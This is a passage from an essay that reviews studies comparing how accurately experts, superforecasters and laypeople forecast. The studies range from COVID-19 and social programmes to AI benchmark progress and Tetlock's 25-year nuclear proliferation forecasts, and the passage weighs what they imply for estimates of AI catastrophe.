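| Told the current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look up the current spending | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' average forecasts were off by 10 to 19 percentage points and the public's by 18 to 32. Only about 8% of the professors had published on the economics of education, and these specialists forecast no better than the others. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that the professors' advantage came from general forecasting skill. When asked to explain their answers, 57% of the public relied on gut feeling, while the professors more often reasoned from principles or things they knew.

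According to the paper, the professors also forecast more accurately how much the information would change people's views, but its averages support this for only one of the two treatments. Telling people the figure lowered support by 18 points, while the professors expected a drop of 16 and the public 6. Offering the link lowered support by 5 points, while the professors expected a drop of 12 and the public 7, so the public was closer.

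Another part of the experiment suggests that laypeople could have done better with little effort. The researchers told some of them that 78% of people had favoured higher spending in a similar survey the year before. Their average forecast for the first group rose only from 47% to 53%. Anyone who had repeated the 78% would have been almost exactly right and beaten the average professor.

### The size of a pandemic

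Experts' forecasts about COVID-19 were badly wrong, but laypeople's were worse. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople four questions about the state of the pandemic on 31 December, nearly nine months ahead. The experts were epidemiologists, clinicians, statisticians, mathematical modellers and one virologist. In the table, an error factor of 2 means that a typical forecast was twice or half the right figure.

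| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' error factor | Laypeople's error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 3.2 | 25.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

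We can roughly apply the weighting formula from the wheat example to these figures. If we treat the error factors as typical errors on a logarithmic scale and assume that the two groups' errors were independent and averaged zero, the best weight on an expert is between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the question. That is probably too low for the first three questions, because both groups' medians were off in the same direction and the laypeople's were further off.

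The laypeople were also more overconfident. For each of the four questions, everyone gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four answers. Experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and laypeople's contained 0.5. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so weak arithmetic evidently doesn't explain most of the gap.

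Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so they may not represent the scientists who advised the government. Some of the experts' advantage probably came from having seen early published estimates of the death rate, which wouldn't help anyone forecast a pandemic in 2060. Understanding how epidemics grow might help, but the survey can't separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge.

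*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, similarly found that healthcare workers forecast better than other people, although both groups underestimated what was coming. Specialists could still be far off over very short periods. Recchia and colleagues describe a mid-March American survey that asked 18 experts in modelling infectious disease how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. The true figure was higher than 15 of them had thought plausible.

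### Studies that found little or no gap

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, found that academics' forecasts were on average no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. This group of social scientists ran two tournaments during the pandemic on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States. In the first, 86 teams of academics made monthly forecasts for a year ahead. In the second, 120 teams made or revised forecasts using six months of new data.

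UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that the academics also did worse than the average of simple statistical models on nine of the 12 topics in the first tournament and on eight in the second. The best teams in the first tournament didn't usually repeat their success.

The design helps explain why the academics had so little advantage over the public. The organisers gave both groups the same three years of data on each topic, so knowing where to find the facts mattered little. The comparison may also have favoured the public, because combining 802 people's forecasts cancels many individual errors. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average of all the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts. About 80% of the academics in the tournaments had also never made forecasts before.

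Within the tournaments, teams whose members had published on a topic forecast it more accurately, though teams that merely felt confident in their expertise didn't. Multidisciplinary teams and teams that relied on past data also did better. Tetlock, however, found that specialists were no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) used a much larger set of forecasts. It covered all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of studies before they come out. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a study's field didn't increase accuracy. People who visit a website to forecast social science are probably unlike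 most of the public, so the gap between academics and ordinary laypeople could be wider.

The evidence on whether confident forecasters are more accurate is mixed. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. In the German study, confident laypeople forecast better than hesitant ones, but confidence made almost no difference among the professors. On this evidence, an outsider would gain little by trusting whoever sounds surest.

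The forecasts in these studies are all of averages across large numbers of people, and a single ambitious policy or invention rarely transforms how so many people behave within a year. Laypeople also have some relevant experience, since the forecasts are about people like them. Neither point applies to AI catastrophe, so these studies are better evidence about what academic training adds to everyday knowledge of human behaviour than about what technical knowledge adds to a forecast of AI.

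### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament on threats to humanity that Karger and colleagues reported is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about events only a few years away, as well as about the next century. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. These covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

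The institute also scored a sample of educated members of the public. According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they were 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

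This is the widest gap between informed forecasters and the public in any of these studies, and it appears on the questions most like those about AI catastrophe. Part of the gap may be due to effort, since the tournament's participants had months to study the questions and argue with each other. In Germany, Grewenig and colleagues found that laypeople who tried harder forecast noticeably better and that a one-euro bonus for correct answers improved laypeople's forecasts, but nothing in the study closed the gap completely.

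### Superforecasters against intelligence analysts

The idea that superforecasters beat experts comes mostly from a contest that began in 2011. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid several teams to forecast world events over four years. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and called the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) repeats a common account that the team easily beat even the intelligence agency's analysts.

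Superforecasters reportedly did 30% better than intelligence analysts, even though the analysts could read classified information. Washington Post journalist David Ignatius published this figure in a 2013 column, citing an unnamed source. The intelligence services never denied it, but outsiders can't fully check it because much of the information about the contest remains classified.

Even if the 30% figure is right, it doesn't show that superforecasters are better forecasters than domain experts. The analysts chose their own questions, so some might have forecast outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. They also made their forecasts on an internal prediction market, where participants trade on the outcomes of events and the price serves as the group's forecast. Markets with few traders tend to be less accurate than a carefully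 weighted average of individual forecasts, which the Good Judgment Project used, so some of the 30% could come from the method of combining forecasts.

Analysts may do better in their everyday work than on a voluntary market. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes of more than 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports, which found that the analysts were underconfident, unlike Tetlock's experts, who were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggested that analysts are cautious because they have to answer for their mistakes.

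There is better evidence that a tested record can make up for missing credentials. DellaVigna and Pope picked forecasters by their accuracy on one treatment and by signs of effort and confidence, then checked their accuracy on other treatments. The top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students chosen this way beat the academic experts by 15%, and the best online workers matched the experts. This method works only when a reader can test people on questions similar to the one that matters, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

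### What each group missed about AI

Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by much more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH tests systems on competition mathematics, MMLU on exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY on understanding long passages.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
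| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because all four results depended on the same general improvement in AI models. The results also count against Tarar's claim that experts exaggerate what their own field will bring about, since the experts expected too little on these questions.

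The domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology. In 2024, direct air capture plants removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had forecast faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI could come partly from general optimism about technology instead of knowledge of how AI systems improve.

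A laboratory trial tested forecasts on a question closer to catastrophic risk, which was how much AI could help an untrained person make a virus. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

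| Group of novices | Actual success rate | Superforecasters' median forecast | Virologists' median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6.6% | 8% | 30% |
| Internet and language models | 5.2% | 16% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Language models made no statistically significant difference to the novices' success, so all three groups overestimated the models' effect. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts.

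Most of the virologists' error came from greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed even without language models. A plausible explanation is that people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard beginners find it. The virologists' median forecasts with and without language models differed by 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the superforecasters' 8. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that specialists exaggerate dangers from their own field.

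The evidence is also weak. Each group had so few forecasters that none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their data, the superforecasters stayed closest and the virologists furthest in over 75% of cases, so this order is likely but far from certain. All the forecasts also concerned the same few numbers from one trial, so a single misjudgement about how capable novices are would affect every forecast a virologist made.

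The Olympiad and the laboratory trial test different parts of the argument about AI catastrophe. AI experts better predicted what a system could do on an exam, while people with a forecasting record seem to have better predicted what novices would achieve with a system's help. This fits Hinton's experience with radiologists and is another reason to ask different experts about different premises.

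### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Neither experts nor superforecasters did especially well in the tournament when the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with two rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

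Tetlock had also found simple extrapolation hard to beat in his 2005 study. *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* reports a similar ranking in another field. Its 242 academics forecast the effects of 11 attempts to change people's views and behaviour on climate change more accurately than 574 members of the public did, but no better than a simple rule of thumb. Experts who only match a rule of thumb can therefore still know considerably more than the public.

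*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies of influenza and COVID-19 in which people tended to forecast case numbers better than mathematical models did. For COVID-19 deaths, a combination of models was more accurate than the human forecasts. The results were the same when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

The institute explains the success of simple rules partly by the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and others concerned things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does very well on such questions, but this has little to do with good judgment. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. There is a 74% chance that none of them happens. In that case, someone who gave them all 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who correctly said 3% scores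 0.0009. The forecaster who said 0% scores worse only if at least one of the events happens.

AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because a forecaster who follows Tarar and gives extinction no chance will have a perfect record unless extinction happens, and then nobody will be left to score the forecast. The trend rule has a different weakness, because the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. It could be the rise in AI's test scores, which makes powerful systems look likely, or humanity's record of survival, which makes catastrophe look unlikely.

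### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on questions a few years ahead would show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. Superforecasters generally gave lower risks for 2100 than domain experts did, but the two groups scored about equally on the short-range questions, so the scores did not favour either group's estimates. Among individual participants, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

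The laboratory trial's forecasters showed a similar pattern over a shorter horizon. Before Parry and colleagues knew the trial's results, they asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% for all 77 forecasters and 0.18% for the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately. That difference is small compared with the spread of all the estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

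Because there was no correlation, a reader can't choose between a high and a low estimate of AI catastrophe by checking who did better on these 38 questions. A superforecaster's record doesn't make their 1% estimate more credible than an expert's 10%. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't add much support for their estimates either, though a reader who thinks fast progress makes catastrophe more likely might reasonably move a little towards them.

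Short-range skill may still be useful at long range. The institute compared forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those beliefs are. If skilled forecasters' estimates were spread evenly around the right answer, and unskilled forecasters' estimates were spread evenly but much more widely, skill would matter a great deal even though its correlation with belief would be zero.

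The correlation covers only the tournament's participants, most of whom were far more accurate than the public, so it does not show that laypeople's estimates for 2100 are as good as anyone else's. Looking for the effect of skill within such a group is like looking for the effect of height on scoring among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall.

With only 38 questions, chance also affects people's scores, which would make any real relationship between skill and estimated risk look weaker. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill. Researchers would then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people, that is only about twice its standard error, so they could easily miss it.

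More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The organisers plan to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who don't.

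## Forecasts scored after five to twenty-five years

The tournament's next results will cover eight years at most. To score longer forecasts, researchers need ones that people wrote down decades ago, and few expected those to show much skill. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) quotes Tetlock's earlier view that there was no evidence of political or economic forecasters predicting anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also checked Tetlock's 2005 book and found that accuracy at five years had fallen less towards chance than he had assumed when he first heard about the decline.

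In 1988 and 1997, alongside the short-range questions for that book, Tetlock asked small groups to forecast events up to 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and he and his colleagues published the scores in 2024. These scores are the most direct test so far of whether experts lose their advantage beyond ten years.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, 4 of them experts on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new states). The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation experts and 9 experts on secession and border disputes. Forecasters could count as experts on both subjects, and in 1997 the researchers asked them to claim expertise only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. The others were highly educated generalists, so the study included no laypeople.

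Each group judged 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, which were countries plus a catch-all entry for terrorists and other non-state groups. They gave the probability that each would officially declare a nuclear arsenal, backed by a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, by secession or by force or negotiation with a neighbour.

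Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. They thought it hopeless to ask who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and pointless to ask whether Iceland would build a bomb. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so this made 5 changes in 42 questions over 25 years, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%.

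The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a rule that always predicts the true base rate. Nobody could have used this rule in 1997, since it relies on knowing how often the events would later happen.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
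| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts' error averaged 0.034 across the three horizons and the generalists' averaged 0.057. The experts' advantage was no smaller at 25 years than at 5. On borders, the experts' error averaged 0.097 and the generalists' averaged 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

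Both groups beat the base-rate rule on both subjects at 25 years. This is some evidence that people can beat chance well past both of Tarar's limits, though he wrote that he sees little such evidence beyond a certain horizon. But the border results are what he would expect of experts, who had written about secession and still forecast it no better than other educated people.

### Where the nuclear experts' advantage came from

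The experts were much better at telling the likely cases from the unlikely ones. For countries that did declare nuclear weapons within 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% and the generalists gave 52%. For countries that didn't, the experts gave 9% and the generalists 13%. The experts' resolution was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated, so a reader couldn't have closed the gap by correcting the generalists' numbers, the way they could with Carla's.

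One proliferation expert whose reasons from 1997 have survived thought that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The expert expected nationalism to outweigh sanctions in South Asia and North Korea, and thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away (it took nine). The expert was unsure about the Middle East, but expected Israel and the United States to make building a bomb difficult there. Tetlock and colleagues think, based on the pattern of forecasts, that most of the proliferation experts shared this view and outsiders didn't.

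The experts may have needed only quite simple knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to four questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. If so, a generalist given those questions might have caught up quickly. But knowing which questions to ask is hard, and Tetlock and colleagues regard it as a large part of expertise.

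They tentatively explain why border experts had no such advantage. Building a bomb depends on nuclear engineering, whose principles are well understood and don't go out of date. Political science has no equally solid principles for predicting when a province will break away. This matches the earlier contrast between the hydrologist and the angler. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it covers only two subjects.

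Forecasting AI catastrophe seems to involve both kinds of question. Whether a training method can produce a system that plans is closer to engineering, and whether governments would regain control after a disaster is closer to secession. On this evidence, there is more reason to give AI researchers extra weight on Carlsmith's technical premises than to give political experts extra weight on his political ones. This weakens the case for asking different experts about different premises, because the political specialists might know little more than other educated people.

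### How much the scores can prove

The 25-year figure of 72% comes from only 34 forecasts by proliferation experts, all about India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report a probability below 0.1% that the experts' advantage would arise by chance, but their test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who rightly judged in 1997 that Pakistan was about to test a weapon earned credit at all three horizons, so the true probability of a chance result must be higher than reported.

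To test whether luck in how history turned out had affected the results, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if events had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, everyone's scores would have been far worse, but the experts would still have been ahead. On borders, experts and generalists would have scored about equally well if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

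The experts still did better when Tetlock and colleagues dropped the easy cases, such as Sweden and Brazil, in several ways. These tests respond to a sceptic who might say that the list contained too many such cases, and that the experts simply read the news about proliferation more carefully. The experts did better when the comparison covered only the three states that went nuclear, and when it also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The second test is more convincing, because a forecaster could win the first just by giving every state a high probability.

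Experts and generalists both forecast under poor conditions. Most people finished all the nuclear questions in about an hour. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. This scale would be useless for AI catastrophe, where forecasts of 1% and 4% may call for quite different responses. It probably also hid some differences between experts and generalists on the less likely candidates.

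Choosing predictable subjects affects the conclusion more than the coarse scale does. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to find out whether any long-range political forecasting was possible, and they say they "loaded the dice" by asking fairly easy questions about a calm period. One success refutes the claim that such forecasting never works, but doesn't show how often it works. Estimating that would require a fair sample of long-range questions, and no one has a list of all possible questions to draw one from.

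The absence of laypeople matters less than it might seem. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the less qualified the comparison group, the easier it is for experts to look good. Members of the public would probably have trailed the experts on nuclear weapons by more than the generalists did, and might well have done worse than both groups on borders. In the short-range studies, too, specialists often beat the public but not other professionals. The 1997 data can't confirm this inference about the public at 25 years.

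### What weights the experts deserved

By a rough calculation, a reader in 1997 should have given a proliferation expert a weight of at least about 0.6. At 25 years the generalists' Brier score was 0.08 and the experts' was 0.05. If none of that error were unavoidable noise, the earlier formula would give the expert a weight of 0.08/(0.05 + 0.08), or about 0.6. Some of it must have been noise, since nobody could have been certain in 1997 about North Korea in 2022. Noise adds equally to both scores, so subtracting it raises the expert's weight. With noise of 0.03, for example, the weight would be 0.05/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 0.7.

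This calculation assumes that the two forecasters' errors were independent and averaged zero. Their errors were probably correlated, because everyone was reading about the same countries, and that would raise the expert's weight further. For borders, the expert and the layperson scored the same, so each would get half the weight. The first result is far from both equal weighting and full deference to the expert, but a single study this small can't establish the exact weight.

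Readers would have had to know in advance in which subject the experts would beat the generalists. The one clue was that the proliferation experts were already slightly ahead at five years and the border experts weren't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that, in general, accuracy falls more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. If that holds elsewhere, readers could use five-year scores to decide whose 25-year forecasts to trust. But two subjects are too few to establish such a rule, and in the tournament on existential risk, short-range accuracy did not help readers choose between high and low estimates for 2100.

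The forecasts can also be used to test Tarar's claim that experts exaggerate the dangers of their own field. Tetlock and colleagues had expected some exaggeration, but the proliferation experts exaggerated less than the generalists. Averaged over all the nuclear questions, the experts overestimated the risk by about 1 percentage point and the generalists by about 3. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, it failed to do so 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, both groups underestimated the chance of change, the experts by about 3 points and the generalists by about 2.

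Neither result shows that AI researchers are free of the bias. The proliferation experts had 50 years of cases to learn from, including many states that had considered a bomb and given up. An expert who had predicted disaster each time would have noticed the mistakes. Still, Tarar presents the exaggeration as a consistent habit of experts, whereas the border experts erred in the other direction.

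The best way to combine the forecasts also depended on the horizon. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average with an algorithm that starts from the base rate and uses how far each person's forecast departs from it. The algorithm is meant for groups whose members have separate evidence, like the two experts in the earlier example who each forecast 30% and whose combined evidence justified about 78%.

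With enough forecasters, the algorithm was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues think forecasters had useful private information about the nearer dates, while their disagreements at 25 years were mostly random error, which averaging removes. Averaging also helped most at 25 years. A reader with several long-range forecasts from people of similar knowledge can therefore reasonably average them. This doesn't justify averaging experts with everyone else, because on nuclear weapons the experts' average forecasts were still better than the generalists'.

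### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Of the questions in the data, this is the closest match to AI catastrophe, because no one had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The last two columns are a rough calculation of the constant yearly risk that would produce each average forecast.

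| Horizon | Experts | Generalists | Experts' yearly risk | Generalists' yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The proliferation experts forecast less risk than the generalists over the first 10 years. The gap at 25 years could be due to chance, and the two groups' 50-year forecasts were almost identical. The experts' forecasts fit a steady risk of about one in 200 a year, while the generalists' imply a risk that falls quickly, which almost nothing in 1997 would have justified expecting. The generalists may have started too high and raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. Or they may have disagreed with each other more than the experts did. Averaging high and low forecasts makes the implied annual risk fall over time, even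 if each person assumes a constant risk.

Because the forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead agree, it makes no difference whose forecast for 2097 a reader trusts. Tetlock and colleagues had hoped to narrow the uncertainty by using the better forecasters' numbers, but those forecasters gave the same numbers as everyone else.

Forecasts differed far more by general outlook than by expertise. The forecasters had rated nuclear deterrence on a scale from extremely fragile to extremely robust, and that rating had a correlation of −0.55 with their forecast for 10 years and −0.77 with their forecast for 100. People who thought deterrence fragile gave much higher risks, and their view of deterrence was more strongly linked to the longer forecast. Estimates of AI catastrophe may follow the same pattern, with experts who share their evidence still far apart because they hold different theories of how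 AI systems or governments behave. A reader who gives more weight to experts as a group would then still have to choose between their theories.

Because there was no nuclear war by 2022, the experts got a better Brier score than the generalists on the 10-year and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues stress that this reversal follows from arithmetic, because whoever gives the lower probability always scores worse when the event happens. The experts' good score on nuclear war is therefore very weak evidence, unlike their score on proliferation, where some of the events happened and others didn't.

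Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophe by a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. If the event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave. A forecaster who said 1% then gets a penalty of 4.6, twice the 2.3 for one who said 10%. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk.

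### How forecasters stretched risk over time

A forecaster who expects a constant risk and gives a country a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 5 years should give it 19% within 10 years and 41% within 25, because the risk accumulates. The 1988 and 1997 forecasters correctly raised their estimates for longer periods, adding an average of 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year forecast and another 8 from the 10-year to the 25-year forecast.

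Their later forecasts were typically 8 points away from what the formula gave for their own 5-year figures. Adding up the risk of each period fitted somewhat worse, with a typical gap of 10 points. Most people who started at 10% or higher ended up below the formula, perhaps because they stayed close to their first answer. Part of the gap comes from the coarse scale. Someone who thought the 5-year risk was 3% had to write zero, and the formula then gives zero for every later date, although a 5-year risk of 3% becomes 14% over 25 years.

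Tetlock and colleagues credit the proliferation experts with better reasoning about cumulative risk as well as better scores, but the evidence for better reasoning is thin. Among people who started at 10% or higher, the experts came closest to the formula, though expertise made no significant difference in a regression on everyone's departures from it. Both groups seem to raise their estimates too little as the time horizon lengthens. If the same is true of forecasts of AI catastrophe, people with a sensible estimate for 2030 could give one that is too low for 2100, and trusting experts over generalists wouldn't fix that.

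### Long-run effects of social programmes

One study includes both laypeople and forecasts that reach beyond five years. David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven randomised trials. Each trial had tested a programme and tracked people for at least five years.

Bernard's Manifund proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, avoided the long wait by using trials that had begun years earlier. Only their early results were public, typically from about two years in, so nobody outside could know what had happened since. A forecast of the ten-year result was therefore close to a real eight-year forecast, and Bernard expected to be able to score it within months.

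Bernard recruited academics through the Social Science Prediction Platform, laypeople through Prolific (which pays people to take part in studies) and experienced forecasters through his contacts. Academics and experienced forecasters were both significantly more accurate than laypeople on every measure of accuracy he used. This is the closest to a direct test of Tarar's comparison over such a period, and it is evidence against giving experts and laypeople equal weight.

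Academics and experienced forecasters were closer in accuracy. Each participant gave a range of possible effects with probabilities attached. The two groups were about equally accurate when Bernard scored only the middle of each range, but the experienced forecasters did better when he scored the full range, because they were more realistic about how wrong they might be. All three groups were overconfident. A reader could therefore have trusted the academics' best guesses as much as the experienced forecasters', but should have widened the academics' ranges.

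Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted, because many of them found $50 an hour too little, so the result for that group is based on few people. He still had enough forecasts to find a difference between the experienced forecasters and the academics. The finding that laypeople did worse doesn't depend on the experienced forecasters.

Bernard and Schoenegger gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or facts about the place where it ran, and none of these measurably improved accuracy. If reading such information doesn't make laypeople better forecasters, academics' advantage probably comes from something that takes longer to learn, such as how rarely social programmes have large effects.

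As in the short-range studies, neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Simple methods can do reasonably well over even longer periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six statistical models on ten economic variables. For the variables that tend to return to an average, a basic model that assumes such a return was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. A well-calibrated model can still give ranges too wide to predict the outcome accurately, but this result shows that people can sometimes know the odds 25 years ahead.

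Like most of the short-range forecasts, these concern averages across many people, which makes them weaker evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe. The forecasters could also start from early results, which no one has for a catastrophe. The trials are more relevant to forecasts of what an AI policy would achieve, because those also compare outcomes with and without the policy.

### Old forecasts of technology

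Besides these two studies, there are decades of published predictions about technology. Muehlhauser looked for evidence in them and concluded that most teach little. Many are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a computer that beat people at chess would count, or one that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can easily be scored against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

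Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Another forecast from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found no count for that exact year and had to guess from counts for other years. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

Hardly anyone recorded what other people would have predicted at the time, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence on how much weight experts deserve. Muehlhauser suggests polling broadly educated people alongside the experts, which would show whether the experts' forecasts were harder to make than they look now. Without such a comparison, a high score may only mean the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because the organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never checked the forecasts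 afterwards.

Published accuracy rates vary widely, and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews several. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that about 38% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted time. This is a wide margin, since a technology predicted for 20 years ahead could arrive anywhere between year 14 and year 26.

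Albright (2002) found that forecasts experts made in 1967 about the year 2000 were much more accurate. About 80% of those on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of those in other fields did. In a study of mental health care over 30 years, 13 of 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

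Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020. The predictions came from five authors or groups writing in the 1990s, including a think-tank analyst, a team of army officers and a novelist who had served in army intelligence. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. Accuracy differed greatly between predictions about gathering and processing information and those about physical effects such as guns and armour. Albright's results for computers suggest that the information predictions were more accurate.

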